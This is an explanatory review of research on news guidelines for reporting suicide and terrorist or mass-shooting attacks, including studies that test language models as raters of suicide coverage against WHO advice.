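No ethics board would let researchers publish dangerous stories at random to measure their effect on suicides. Stories of recovery are easier to test, so this part of the guidance has randomised trials behind it. *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation* (Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues, 2022) uses individual participant data from eight trials with 2,350 people in Austria and Australia.

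In a typical trial, some participants read a newspaper article of about 500 words in which a person described getting through a suicidal crisis. The others read an article of similar length on an unrelated subject, such as residents annoyed by a building project. The longest intervention was a three-hour television documentary about men, mental health and asking for help. Participants then answered questions about suicidal thoughts, immediately in half the trials and one or four weeks later in the others.

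The main analysis covered 569 people with some vulnerability to suicide, in six trials. Those who saw a recovery story scored 0.22 standard deviations lower on suicidal thoughts than those who did not (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve, about 59 per cent of the people who saw the story would score below the control group's average, compared with 50 per cent of the control group.

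That effect is small, and it shrank to 0.06, no longer distinguishable from zero, when the researchers included participants with low vulnerability. It shrank less, to 0.13, when they included stories told by peers or professionals instead of the person who had been in crisis. They found no clear change in willingness to seek help.

The main analysis warrants some caution. "Vulnerable" usually meant that a participant scored above their trial's median for suicidal thoughts, which can be a low score in a healthy group. The researchers also chose to focus the main analysis on this group after registering their plan, although the original plan already separated people by vulnerability.

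The trials are fairly good evidence that such stories are safe. This had been an open question because people with suicidal thoughts are also the most affected by stories about deaths. The trials don't show that the stories prevent deaths, because none was designed to measure deaths. WHO overstates the results when it writes that eight trials have identified protective effects. According to the meta-analysis, four of the eight found some reduction in suicidal thoughts and four found no significant change.

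### Logic's song

The best evidence on how recovery stories affect suicide deaths comes from a song that the American rapper Logic released in April 2017. Its title is the phone number of the US National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, and it tells of a caller who wants to die, speaks to a counsellor and comes through the crisis.

Niederkrotenthaler, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Logic's hip hop song "1-800-273-8255" with Lifeline calls and suicides*, used Twitter posts to identify the 34 days when the song received the most attention, which followed its release and performances at two televised award shows. They predicted daily Lifeline calls and suicides from earlier trends, allowing for several celebrity deaths and a television series about a teenager's suicide. Over the 34 days, the Lifeline received 9,915 more calls than predicted (6.9 per cent), and there were 245 fewer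 suicides than predicted (5.5 per cent), with a confidence interval of 36 to 453 fewer.

The evidence that calls increased is convincing. The increase appeared after each of the three events and was largest after the one that held attention longest. The evidence that suicides fell is much weaker. The fall was statistically significant only when the researchers combined all three events, as they had planned to do. When they added two smaller peaks of attention, around the release of the video and a news item about the song's effect, it was no longer significant. Nobody knows whether the people who called, or those who didn't die, had heard the song.

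Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues note that some messages meant to prevent suicide have preceded increases in suicides, and that these messages typically focused on deaths and attempts. If so, an article's stated purpose is a poor guide to its effect, and what happens to the person in the story matters more.

### The Vienna subway

Guidelines prevent deaths only if journalists read them and change their coverage in ways that reduce suicides. Evidence that coverage can cause deaths is therefore not enough to show that the guidelines work.

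The classic success was in Vienna, where subway suicides rose sharply from 1984 amid dramatic press coverage. In mid-1987 the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention issued guidelines and began talking to newspapers. Subway suicides and attempts then fell by more than 80 per cent from the first half of that year to the second, as Etzersdorfer and Sonneck reported in *Preventing Suicide by Influencing Mass-Media Reporting* (1998). Suicides alone fell by 75 per cent, and the decrease lasted at least five years.

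A fall that large and sudden, right after the newspapers changed their reporting, is hard to dismiss. It may exaggerate the effect somewhat, because the campaign began at a peak, when some decline was likely anyway, and there was no comparison city. According to Sonneck, Etzersdorfer and Nagel-Kuess (1994), in *Imitative suicide on the Viennese subway*, the talks ended in an agreement not to report suicides. Vienna is therefore good evidence that less coverage of a particular kind of death can reduce such deaths, but weaker evidence on whether a carefully written article is safer than a careless one.

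Later work found that Austria's national suicide rate also declined after the guidelines, most clearly in regions whose newspapers had cooperated most. That pattern strengthens the case that the guidelines contributed, since a decline caused by a national change in medicine or the economy would not obviously follow newspaper circulation.

### What guidelines change

*Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) pooled 15 before-and-after studies from 11 countries and regions to see whether other countries had similar results. Fourteen of the studies measured reporting. The risk ratio in the table is the share of articles that complied with a recommendation after the guidelines came out, divided by the share that complied before. If 30 per cent of articles complied before, a ratio of 1.56 would mean that about 47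 per cent complied afterwards.

| Recommendation | Studies | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teach the facts about suicide | 13 | 1.56 (1.30 to 1.88) |
| Do not describe the method | 12 | 1.33 (1.15 to 1.53) |
| Do not reduce the cause to one factor | 10 | 1.16 (1.02 to 1.33) |
| Say where to get help | 8 | 3.48 (0.92 to 13.10) |
| Tell stories of coping | 7 | 2.04 (0.83 to 5.03) |
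| Do not name the place | 7 | 1.12 (0.90 to 1.38) |
| Do not sensationalise, romanticise or normalise | 11 | 1.12 (0.98 to 1.29) |
| Keep headlines plain | 12 | 1.06 (0.99 to 1.13) |
| Do not use photographs or footage | 11 | 0.99 (0.94 to 1.04) |
| Do not report suicide notes | 6 | 0.96 (0.93 to 1.00) |

Only the first three rows show a clear improvement. The evidence for the third is the weakest, because small studies tended to report different effects from large ones, a possible sign of publication bias. There may have been large gains in some countries in the rows on help and coping, but the results varied too much to tell.

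A ratio close to 1 can mean that journalists ignored a rule or that most of them already followed it. If 95 per cent of articles already leave out suicide notes, perfect compliance afterwards would give a ratio of only 1.05. The ratio also depends on human judgement about whether an article "educates the public" or "oversimplifies", and none of the studies used the validated scales for rating suicide coverage.

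The apparent success in a Toronto study, one of the 15, was mixed. *Changes in Media Reporting Quality and Suicides Following National Media Engagement* (Sinyor, Ekstein and colleagues, 2024) compared articles in large newspapers and news sites before and after several years of forums, symposia and informal talks with journalists. The share that mentioned a method in the text fell from 53 to 18 per cent, and the share that listed sources of help rose from 1 to 28 per cent. But the share with simplistic explanations rose from 9 to 21 per cent, and the share that described a method in detail went from 12 to 17 per cent, a difference that chance could explain.

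Part of the improvement may reflect a change of topic. The share of articles about a particular person's death or suicidality fell from 78 per cent before the campaign to 34 per cent afterwards, and articles about research or policy have less reason to mention a method. Even at the end, in 2020 and 2021, more than half of 3,065 articles described a death or an attempt, and fewer than 4 per cent told a story of survival.

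Romanticised accounts were also rare in Toronto, at about 1 per cent of articles both before and after. The coders had to drop one item, whether an article approved of suicide, because they could no longer agree on it reliably. Approval is an obvious item to include in a harm rubric, so anyone writing one should be aware that raters may not agree on it.

The content of the guidelines matters too. Canadian journalists issued their own guidelines in 2014, suggesting that people do not imitate suicides reported in the media and urging reporters to cover suicides the way they cover murders. Sinyor and colleagues found that harmful content did not decrease in the months that followed and that several faults became more common.

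### Whether guidelines save lives

Only three of the 15 studies counted deaths, one from Austria and two from Canada. The later Canadian study, in Toronto, found a decrease of about five suicides a month, which was not statistically significant. Pooling all three, Scotti Requena and colleagues estimated that suicides after the guidelines were at 0.97 times their earlier rate, with a confidence interval from 0.84 to 1.11. The three results differed so much that the average means little, and the researchers draw no firm conclusion from it. They do say that guidelines appear to cause no harm. That is plausible given what the guidelines ask for, but the interval is compatible with anything from a 16 per cent decrease to an 11 per cent increase.

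A small group of researchers has produced much of this evidence. Thomas Niederkrotenthaler co-led the writing of the WHO guide, was first author of both earlier meta-analyses and the study of Logic's song, and co-wrote the 2026 review and the Toronto study. The group has published results that disappoint supporters of guidelines, which is reassuring, but more independent work would help.

More studies of annual suicide totals may not show whether the guidelines prevent suicides. If one celebrity's death a year raises suicides by 13 per cent for a month, guidelines that eliminated the effect entirely would lower the annual total by about 1 per cent. This would be worth doing, since WHO puts the number of suicides worldwide at more than 700,000 a year, but changes in the economy or in medical care could easily hide it. A better test would compare suicides in the weeks after individual celebrity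 deaths between places where the press followed the guidelines and places where it did not. This would require rating thousands of articles for compliance, which researchers have begun to do with language models.

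## Language models as raters of suicide news

To rate thousands of articles against the WHO guide, researchers must first turn its advice into questions that different raters will answer the same way. Elyoseph, Levkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Applying language models for suicide prevention*, gave two language models 15 such questions from an earlier study of Israeli newspapers. Each answer is 1 if the article has a given feature and 0 if it does not, and the article's score is the sum of the answers.

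### From advice to yes-or-no questions

The table sets the questions beside the WHO advice they most resemble.

| WHO advice | Questions in the prompt |
| --- | --- |
| Keep headlines plain | 1. Does the headline mention suicide? |
| Do not make it the top story or repeat it unduly | 2. Is the article on the front page? |
| Take extra care with celebrities | 3. Does it describe the person as a celebrity? |
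| Do not reduce the cause to one factor | 4. Does it give a single reason? 5–7. Does it hint at a link with a life event, social status or mental state? |
| Do not use photographs or footage | 8. Does it include inappropriate images? |
| Teach the facts | 9. Does it present myths? 13. Does it leave out warning signs and risk factors? |
| Do not sensationalise, romanticise or normalise | 10. Does it glorify the act? |
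| Do not describe the method | 11. Does it describe the method in detail? |
| Do not name or describe the place | 12. Does it describe the location? |
| Say where to get help | 14–15. Does it leave out information on prevention, or on intervention? |
| Tell stories of people who coped | None |
| Do not report suicide notes | None |

The researchers left questions 2 and 8, which the text alone can't answer, out of the totals, so 13 count.

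Some of the WHO advice changes meaning when it is turned into questions in the prompt. WHO asks for care in covering celebrities, but question 3 records only whether the person was one, so a restrained obituary gets the same 1 as a lurid one. The questions about causes can even give a higher score to an article that follows the advice better. An article that blames a death entirely on a break-up scores 2, with one point for giving a single reason and one for the life event. A second article explains that the person had lost a job, was struggling with life as a soldier and had long been depressed. It follows the advice much better but can score 3, for the event, the status and the mental state. A rater could avoid this by reading "insinuate", the verb in the prompt, as covering only unsupported hints, but the prompt doesn't include that instruction.

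Researchers also disagree about which answer is good. *Assessing the Use of Media Reporting Recommendations by the World Health Organization*, a study of Chinese news, counts a story as following the recommendations when it acknowledges the link between suicide and mental disorders such as depression. A similar story scores a 1 on Question 7, the same mark as for glorifying the death.

### Scales for human raters

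Suicide researchers had already built and tested scales of this kind for people to use. The best known is PRINTQUAL. *Newspaper reporting on a cluster of suicides in the UK* (John, Hawton and colleagues, 2017) applied it to 577 articles about deaths among young people around Bridgend in Wales. The scale lists 19 faults and 4 good features, each marked present or absent, and totals the two groups separately. The median article had three faults, and almost half of the articles had none of the good features.

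Trained coders agreed well on most PRINTQUAL items (a kappa of at least 0.75 on a test set of 30 articles). They agreed less, though still acceptably, on recommended and discouraged phrases, places known for suicides, and explicit detail about the method. The lower agreement on method detail is unfortunate because the rule on methods has the best evidence behind it. It is easy to see that an article mentions a method, but the coders had to decide how much detail makes it explicit.

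PRINTQUAL also has weights, based on expert judgement, for researchers who want some faults to count more than others. In *Development of the PRINTQUAL-Web Tool for Assessing the Quality of Online News*, Jarvis, Alves and colleagues (2025) adapted the scale and its weights to websites and warned that agree-or-disagree ratings may miss nuance. *The Tool for Evaluating Media Portrayals of Suicide (TEMPOS)* partly addresses this by defining three levels of adherence for each recommendation.

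Nutt, Kidd and Matthews (2014) report in *Assessing the Adherence to Guidelines of Media Reporting of Suicide* that another scale, the Risk of Imitative Suicide Scale, appears to separate articles that follow the guidelines from articles that don't. That is useful, but it is different from predicting copycat deaths, which the scale's name suggests it does.

### Forty Hebrew articles

Elyoseph and colleagues chose 40 articles mainly about suicide from Israel's two most widely read newspapers. Two psychology students rated them independently. ChatGPT-4 and Claude Opus then rated the same articles, with a prompt that told the model to act as a professor and newspaper editor and to work through the questions step by step.

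| Pair of raters | Reported agreement (95% confidence interval) | Approximate agreement of single ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The two students | 0.92 (0.85 to 0.96) | 0.85 |
| ChatGPT-4 and student 2 | 0.87 (0.75 to 0.93) | 0.77 |
| ChatGPT-4 and student 1 | 0.81 (0.64 to 0.90) | 0.68 |
| Claude and student 2 | 0.78 (0.49 to 0.90) | 0.64 |
| Claude and student 1 | 0.73 (0.46 to 0.86) | 0.57 |
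| ChatGPT-4 and Claude | 0.68 (0.27 to 0.85) | 0.52 |

The reported figures are intraclass correlations between total scores. This statistic can measure the reliability of either a single rater's score or the average of two raters' scores, and the second is higher because averaging cancels some of the noise. Elyoseph and colleagues don't say which version they used, but their confidence intervals and other statistics fit the averaged one. If so, a reported value *r* corresponds to *r*/(2 − *r*) for single ratings, which gives the last column.

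The last column is the relevant one for a developer who scores each page once with one model. ChatGPT-4 still comes fairly close to the students there. The two models agree only moderately with each other, so switching models would change many of the scores, as it did with Mendu and colleagues' prompt. Elyoseph and colleagues suggest that Claude did worse partly because they had designed the prompt for ChatGPT.

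The researchers also grouped the questions into four dimensions and tested whether the four raters' scores differed on each. The scores differed on prominence (such as the headline), complexity (the causes given) and sensationalism, but not detectably on prevention information (p = 0.97). The test only detects a rater who tends to score higher or lower than the others, so this result doesn't show that the raters agreed about prevention. Two raters could disagree about half the articles, equally often in each direction, and the test would find no difference. The researchers had planned to measure agreement on each dimension as well, but they report no figures for it.

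### Which way the scores run

It isn't clear whether a high total means a better or a worse article. The prompt gives a 1 for each fault and words the last three questions so that missing information also earns a 1, so a high total should mean a worse article. Yet Elyoseph and colleagues present the average totals as compliance with the WHO guidelines and describe Claude, which had the lowest average, as estimating lower compliance. Elsewhere they take ChatGPT-4's higher scores on complexity as a sign that it was stricter.

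Those readings are incompatible. Claude's average score was 6.43, while the other three raters' averages were between 7.15 and 7.54. Claude scored the articles differently, but the paper gives no safe basis for calling it harsh or lenient. This doesn't affect the agreement figures, provided all four raters used the scale in the same direction.

### Three languages

An overlapping team published a larger study the same year, *The Role of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Evaluating Adherence to Responsible Press* (Elyospeh, Nobile and colleagues, 2025; the journal spells the first author's name slightly differently). It used 120 newspaper articles, 40 each in English, Hebrew and French. Two people rated each article, as did GPT-4o and Claude Opus 3. Agreement with the average human score was 0.79 for GPT-4o, 0.72 for Claude and 0.81 for the average of the two models. The paper also gives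 the first and last of these figures, as 0.793 and 0.812, for agreement between the human raters and between the models. This looks like a copying error, so the study has no usable figure for human agreement to compare the models with.

The average totals were almost identical, 7.00 for the people and 7.12 for the models, but agreement was weaker on individual articles. The gap between the human and model totals had a standard deviation of 1.19 points, not much less than the spread of the human totals across articles (1.46). The scores are therefore much better for comparing two newspapers, where the errors largely cancel out, than for deciding whether to keep a particular page.

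Elyospeh and colleagues print all four sets of answers for one Hebrew article. This table leaves out six questions, which every rater scored 0.

| Question | Person 1 | Person 2 | GPT-4o | Claude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Headline mentions suicide | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4. Single reason | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5. Link with a life event | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6. Link with social status | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
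| 7. Link with mental state | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 14. No prevention information | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 15. No intervention information | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 |

Person 1 and Claude both gave a total of 3, which would count as perfect agreement, but the only fault they both marked was the link with mental state. The two people disagreed about prevention, the dimension on which the first study found no difference. Both models disagreed with both people on whether the headline mentioned suicide, which ought to be the easiest question on the list.

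GPT-4o's agreement with people also varied by language. It was 0.90 for Hebrew and French but 0.61 for English, according to the study's supplement, *WHO Guidelines for Responsible Coverage of Suicide in the Press*. The researchers point out that the people who rated the English articles were not native speakers. The choice of newspapers may matter too, because this kind of agreement falls when the articles in a set are of similar quality, even if the raters make no more mistakes. The English articles came from *The Guardian* and *The New York Times*, and the French ones from regional dailies.

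All of these models are several generations old, and current ones may well do better. But a developer would still need results for each question, because a good average can include poor results on some of them. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025) tested language models on labelling themes in health news. Llama 3.1-8B, a small model that is also old by now, had a kappa of 0.75 against human labels on racial disparities and a stigmatising name, but only 0.24 on global relations. It was right about the human-interest theme in 91 per cent of articles, yet found only a third of the articles that had it. Its accuracy was high because most articles did not have that theme. Accuracy would be misleading in the same way for glorifying descriptions of suicide in any newspaper that seldom prints them.

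### Automatic rewriting

The newest result comes from a conference abstract, *A Scalable AI-Based System for Evaluating and Enhancing Responsible Media Coverage* (Levi-Belz and Elyoseph, 2026), which again covers 120 articles in English, Hebrew and French. The system's agreement with expert raters was 0.77. It then rewrote every article to fit the WHO guidelines, and average adherence rose from about 45 to about 85 per cent. A new set of people rated the rewritten articles and confirmed the improvement, which matters because a system could easily overrate its own rewrites.

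The abstract doesn't name the model or report any check on whether the rewritten articles kept their facts or whether an editor would print them. Much of the gain may also have come from easy changes. If the system still used the 13 questions, a rise of 40 percentage points is about five answers per article. A standard closing paragraph about warning signs, prevention and treatment could change three of them, and a new headline could change a fourth, without any edits to the body of the story. Adding a helpline number to the end of a web page that romanticises a death would raise its score in the same way.

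Together with the two earlier studies, this is decent evidence that a language model can apply a public-health code to newspaper articles and that its totals will roughly match those of trained people. None of these studies compared the scores with what happened to readers. According to the abstract, the system can help reduce imitation, but the study measured only adherence, which is a doubtful proxy for harm when every question counts the same. An article whose only fault is describing a method in detail scores 1 out of 13, the same as one whose only fault is hinting that being a student had something to do with the death. A developer would do better to keep the answers separate and treat the one about methods as a warning by itself.

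### Forums and fiction

Every article in the three studies came from the press. In the first two, the researchers also removed articles that mentioned suicide only in passing or used the word as a metaphor, and both kinds are common on the web.

The questions are written for news stories. A forum post by someone who writes that a divorce has left them depressed and thinking about suicide can score 6, with one point each for the single reason, the life event, the mental state and the three kinds of missing information. A post that tells readers death would be a beautiful release might score only 4, for glorifying suicide and for the same three omissions, because no question covers whether the text encourages anyone to die. Novels also gain points, since hardly any list warning signs.

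These are faults in the questions, and smaller models trained for other media have done reasonably well with categories chosen for those media. In *Detecting potentially harmful and protective suicide-related content*, classifiers sorted suicide-related tweets about as well as people did in most cases, and those that used context clearly outperformed those that counted words. Metzler, Baginski and colleagues (2024) did the same for broadcast media in *A machine learning approach to detect potentially harmful and protective suicide-related content*, and found that performance depended strongly on the number of labelled examples and much less on how hard they had expected each category to be. A classifier for forum posts therefore looks feasible, if someone writes questions that suit forums and pays for enough labels.

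## Coverage of terrorism and mass shootings

Guidelines on suicide are written with vulnerable readers in mind, while guidelines on terrorism and mass shootings also have to deal with attackers who want coverage and may have planned the attack to get it. Schmid (2023), in *Prevention of (Ab-) Use of Mass Media by Terrorists (and vice versa)*, describes how terrorists have exploited the press's interest in bad news since the second half of the nineteenth century, while news organisations have attracted large audiences by covering the attacks. UNESCO's handbook on the problem, Marthoz's *Terrorism and the Media* (2017), aims to help journalists inform the public without helping terrorists turn people against each other.

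### What the guidelines ask for

The best-known rule limits use of the attacker's name and picture. Tom and Caren Teves founded the campaign No Notoriety after a gunman killed their son Alex in a cinema in Aurora, Colorado, in 2012. No Notoriety's *Q & A with Our Founders* asks news organisations to print the name no more than once per piece and never in a headline, and to keep the photograph off the top half of the front page. The rule does not apply while the attacker is at large, because a name and a face may help the police. The founders argue that fame is a reward, so withholding it removes one motive for the next attack. They list attackers who said they wanted fame, including the gunman in Parkland, Florida, who recorded a video predicting that people would learn who he was from the news.

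RTDNA's *Mass Shootings*, from the American association of broadcast journalists, recommends using the attacker's name only when the story makes no sense without it. SAVE's *Recommendations for Reporting on Mass Shootings*, from a group of experts led by a suicide-prevention charity, covers pictures in more detail, advising editors to show only the attacker's face, crop out weapons and uniforms, and never put the attacker's photograph beside a victim's. It also adopts several rules from suicide reporting, such as not blaming the attack on a single problem and not portraying the attacker as a hero or a tortured soul. Unlike most news style guides, it recommends describing what the attacker did as illegal and harmful.

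The guidelines disagree about publishing attackers' manifestos. No Notoriety opposes publishing them in all cases, while SAVE allows quotation when it adds important information. MEAA, Australia's journalists' union, tells its members not to publish a manifesto or violent footage "to get clicks and page views", but nobody could check an editor's motive from the published article. The reason for restraint is much the same in each case. Attackers often write manifestos for publication and sometimes send them directly to a newsroom, as the Virginia Tech attacker did with a package for NBC News, so an editor who prints one carries out part of the attacker's plan.

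The rule against operational detail has a different purpose, which is to keep attackers from learning from earlier ones. Boyd and Molyneux (2021), in *Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes*, call this imitation and distinguish it from contagion, in which coverage incites someone to attack. *When severe violence becomes a script* (2026) summarises research by the criminologist Ray Surette, who found that a minority of prisoners had tried a crime they had seen depicted, usually borrowing the technique. Surette concludes that copying is more common in property crime, where the media can supply usable instructions, than in expressive violence, where most people lack motivation rather than instructions. If so, a shooting report that glorifies the attacker may be more dangerous than one that gives too much detail.

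The Jed Foundation, a youth mental health charity that contributed to the SAVE guide, advises against digital re-creations of the crime scene. But No Notoriety wants reporters to investigate how an attack happened as well as why, and SAVE's warning signs include watching a site in advance and stockpiling weapons. These are also steps in preparing an attack, though SAVE's list doesn't explain how to carry them out. A rule against operational detail therefore has to depend on how much a text explains as well as which activities it mentions.

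Most of the guidelines recommend giving victims more attention. RTDNA wants coverage to give their stories much more weight than the attacker's and to focus on their lives rather than the violence. This attention can harm the people concerned. In a survey behind the Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Recommended Practices for Media Outlets Working with Mass Shooting Survivors* (2025), 47 per cent of the survivors who had dealt with the media found the experience exploitative. The survey covered more than 165 survivors from 48 American communities, according to Nieman Reports' *Journalists Can Do Better Covering Mass Shootings*. A warm, respectful portrait of a victim may exist only because a reporter would not leave the family alone, and the text would not show this.

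### The Christchurch protocol

On 15 March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, killing 51 people and streaming the attack live on Facebook. The first day's coverage was uneven. Sky News Australia ran footage from inside a mosque with the bodies blurred, and Sky TV in New Zealand took the channel off air for four days in response. The ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, said it would not publicise the attacker's manifesto, but one of its political correspondents read from it live. RNZ, New Zealand's public radio network, described some of the manifesto's claims that day and then decided not to do so again.

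The prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, said she would never say the attacker's name. A judge ordered the media to blur his face in courtroom photographs to protect his right to a fair trial. Nieman Reports' *When you see me on the news, you’ll know who I am* notes that some outlets blurred the courtroom photographs but also published other pictures that showed his face.

Editors from five news organisations (NZME, TVNZ, RNZ, Mediaworks and Stuff) then agreed on joint rules for the trial, published as the NZ Media Freedom Committee's *Reporting the Trial of Brenton Tarrant* (2019). They expected the accused to use the courtroom as a platform. Nieman Lab compares the prospect with Norway's 2012 trial of Anders Breivik, which some criticised for giving a mass murderer an extended chance to promote racist views.

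The protocol's rules vary in strictness. Outlets would limit coverage of statements that "actively champion" white supremacist or terrorist ideology, including the manifesto, only as far as open justice allowed. They would not report or broadcast any message, image, symbol or hand signal from the accused or his associates that promoted white supremacy, and they would pixellate any signal that was unavoidable in a picture. They would send experienced journalists wherever possible.

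The firm ban suits hand signals because readers lose almost nothing when an editor blurs one. Statements in court may be evidence, so the editors left themselves room to report them. The protocol's phrase "actively champion" also leaves reporters free to cover a prosecutor's account of the attacker's beliefs or an expert's explanation of where they came from, since neither champions those beliefs. The first rule is therefore about framing, and the same sentence from the manifesto could be acceptable in one report and unacceptable in another.

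The New Zealand editors' protocol doesn't restrict the use of the attacker's name or face, and its title includes his name. The editors were mainly trying to stop the spread of an ideology. No Notoriety tries to deny attackers fame and accepts press discussion of their motives, so an article could easily satisfy one set of rules and break the other.

The trial never took place because the accused, who had pleaded not guilty in June 2019, changed his pleas to guilty in March 2020. At the sentencing hearing that August, where he received life in prison without parole, dozens of survivors and bereaved relatives addressed the court over several days, while he declined to speak. Coverage of the hearing could therefore centre on the victims, as the guidelines recommend, but the protocol had little to do with this, because the defendant made no speech for editors to leave out. Christchurch shows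 that competing newsrooms can agree on such rules, but the rules weren't tested against a defendant determined to use the witness box to promote his views.

### Whether attacks spread

Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2015), in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, looked for clustering in the dates of American attacks. They defined a mass killing as an incident in which four or more people were killed. In their model, incidents occur at a background rate, and each one raises the chance of another by an amount that decays exponentially. If an incident incites *n* others and the effect lasts *T* days on average, then *s* days later it adds (*n*/*T*)e^(−*s*/*T*) to the number expected that day. For mass killings with firearms, the best fit was a *T* of 13 days and an *n* of at least 0.30 (p = 0.0015). Because incited attacks can incite others, an *n* of 0.30 means each incident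 would eventually lead to about 0.3/(1 − 0.3), or 0.43, more.

That would be a large effect. However, the model uses the timing of attacks rather than the amount of coverage, so it can show that attacks cluster but not that newspapers or television caused the clustering.

Other researchers have found little or no evidence of contagion. According to *When severe violence becomes a script*, Lankford and Tomek used a different definition and model and found no more clustering than chance would produce. Fox and colleagues found that shootings increase coverage but that coverage has little detectable short-term effect on shootings. *When severe violence becomes a script* argues that the findings conflict less than they appear to, because some studies test whether the overall rate of attacks rises and others test whether a particular attacker copied a particular predecessor. A few attackers could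 therefore be obvious imitators without changing the national figures. This distinction doesn't reconcile Towers and colleagues with Lankford and Tomek, since both looked for clustering over time. They seem to disagree over which incidents to count and how to model them, and there is no agreed definition of a mass shooting to settle the dispute.

*What have we learned from the time trend of mass shootings* (2018) measured coverage by counting online reports and found an association with the incidence of shootings. For each shooting, it considered only the previous incident, and it could not measure the influence of social networks. Online coverage also rose and fell with the public's searches, so it is hard to tell whether the press was creating interest or responding to it.

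The evidence that individual attackers copy one another is much harder to dispute. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* (2026) traces the influence of the man who attacked a synagogue in Pittsburgh in 2018. The attacker at a synagogue in Poway, California, mentioned him five times in a manifesto, and the attacker at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, wrote his name on a gun. But regular users of extremist forums could have learned his name there, so these cases don't show that more discreet press coverage would have prevented either attack.

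*The effect of media attention on terrorism* (Jetter, 2017) is the most informative study of terrorism coverage. Worse attacks get more coverage and may also come in series, so a correlation between coverage and later attacks would not show that coverage causes them. Jetter therefore used natural disasters in the United States, which push other stories out of the *New York Times* but shouldn't affect the plans of a terrorist group abroad. Across 61,132 attack days in 201 countries, one additional article about terrorism in a country led to an estimated 1.4 more attacks there over the following week, with three casualties on average.

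The design assumes that an American disaster affects foreign attacks only by displacing coverage. This is reasonable, though a disaster might also, for example, distract the American government. The figure of 1.4 probably reflects more than the effect of a single article, because when the *New York Times* has no room for a story, other outlets are likely to give it less attention too. The Global Coalition's *Does media attention encourage terrorism and facilitate recruitment?*, an account of this research for general readers, concludes that less coverage of terrorism means fewer attacks. That may be right for groups that depend on publicity, but it would be rash to apply the figure of 1.4 to lone gunmen in the United States.

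WHO considers the evidence on attacks thinner than the evidence on suicide, which seems fair. The studies also leave parts of the guidelines untested. They examine the timing of attacks or the number of articles, and none compares reports that name the attacker with reports that don't, or reports that quote a manifesto with reports that paraphrase it. Jetter's result supports publishing fewer articles but doesn't show how to word them.

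### One article or all the coverage

Some norms concern what an article contains, and others concern how much coverage there is and how it is distributed. The Jed Foundation, for example, recommends limiting live press events and the period over which the media cover an attack. A UNESCO training manual, as summarized by the Communication Initiative, warns that attacks by Muslims get significantly more attention than others, and that attacks in the West get a great deal, although 96 per cent of the victims in 2016 were elsewhere. Even if every article were accurate and restrained, readers would still get a false idea of who terrorists are.

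| Norm | Where an editor has to look |
| --- | --- |
| Attribute loaded labels | One article |
| Leave out manifestos, slogans and operational detail | One article |
| Do not glorify the attacker or give a single cause | One article |
| Avoid superlatives such as "deadliest" | One article, and the format it appears in |
| Use the attacker's name sparingly | One article, and the number of articles |
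| Give victims more weight | One article, and the rest of the outlet's coverage |
| Give attackers of different backgrounds the same context | Articles about comparable attacks |
| Limit live events and the period of coverage | All the coverage |
| Do not concentrate on one region or one kind of attacker | All the coverage |

Poynter (2017), a school for journalists, would keep superlatives out of teasers and tweets but allow them in a full report that supplies context, so the rule on superlatives depends on format. SAVE simply advises against them. The table row about context comes from MEAA, which tells journalists to ask whether they would explain a white or Australian-born attacker's background the same way as anyone else's. An editor can answer that only by comparing articles.

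No Notoriety's limit on the use of an attacker's name applies to each article separately. If a thousand outlets each publish one article that uses the name once, every article complies and the name still appears a thousand times. A single editor can do little about that, but a developer assembling a pretraining corpus has more control because it can decide how many of the articles to include.

### The case for publishing

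The usual objections to restraint are that the public has a right to know who committed a crime, and that nobody can prevent the next attack without understanding the last one. The No Notoriety campaign replies that researchers and the public need to know the attacker's mindset, background and motives, but don't need a name or photograph for that. This is a good answer to a newspaper that wants to repeat the name in every paragraph. It is weaker when reporters are investigating whether the police ignored a warning or a shop sold a gun illegally, because witnesses and records are hard to find without a name. The campaign's actual rule allows one mention per piece, so it still permits this kind of reporting.

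Limiting coverage of a trial is a further problem because people who cannot attend rely on reporters. The New Zealand editors described themselves as the "eyes and ears of the public", and many victims' relatives lived abroad and could follow the case only through the media. An agreement among rival news organisations to omit material also deserves scrutiny, but Campbell remarked in *Gordon Campbell on the Christchurch shooter trial coverage* that the protocol had hardly been reported outside *The Guardian*. The committee did publish its rules, so readers could at least find out what would be left out.

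Extremist ideas are harder to handle than names. A paper in the Columbia Journalism Review argues that journalism has a responsibility to help society cope with terrorism and that this requires independent, critical reporting. If reporters never explain what an attacker believed, curious readers may first encounter the ideas in the attacker's own words, without rebuttal. A paraphrase with short quotations and an explanation of what is false would probably serve most readers better than silence or the full document.

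Historians and researchers need more than a paraphrase. The study of the Pittsburgh attack names the attackers, quotes their manifestos and reproduces a photograph of the Buffalo gun with the name on it. It could hardly have documented the imitation without these details. The No Notoriety page avoids the attackers' names but quotes several of them on the fame they hoped for, because those quotations are its evidence. Rules meant for a front page would count against both documents, although neither glorifies the attackers.

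### The word "terrorist"

BBC journalists may use the word "terrorist" only when they attribute it to someone else. The rule caused a national argument in October 2023, after Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza and BBC headlines called the attackers "militants". As Tobitt (2023) reported in *BBC defends decision not to use word ‘terrorist’ in Hamas reporting*, the guidelines say that the word carries a value judgement and can be "a barrier rather than an aid to understanding". Under the guidelines, journalists should describe what happened and use more specific words, such as "bomber" or "kidnapper".

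Grant Shapps, then defence secretary, said that the BBC was implying an equivalence between the two sides and needed to fix its "moral compass". John Simpson, one of its longest-serving correspondents, replied that calling someone a terrorist means taking sides. The BBC also pointed out that it had reported Hamas's status as a banned terrorist organisation in Britain and elsewhere, and had broadcast people who called its members terrorists. The dispute was therefore about whether the BBC should use the word in its own voice.

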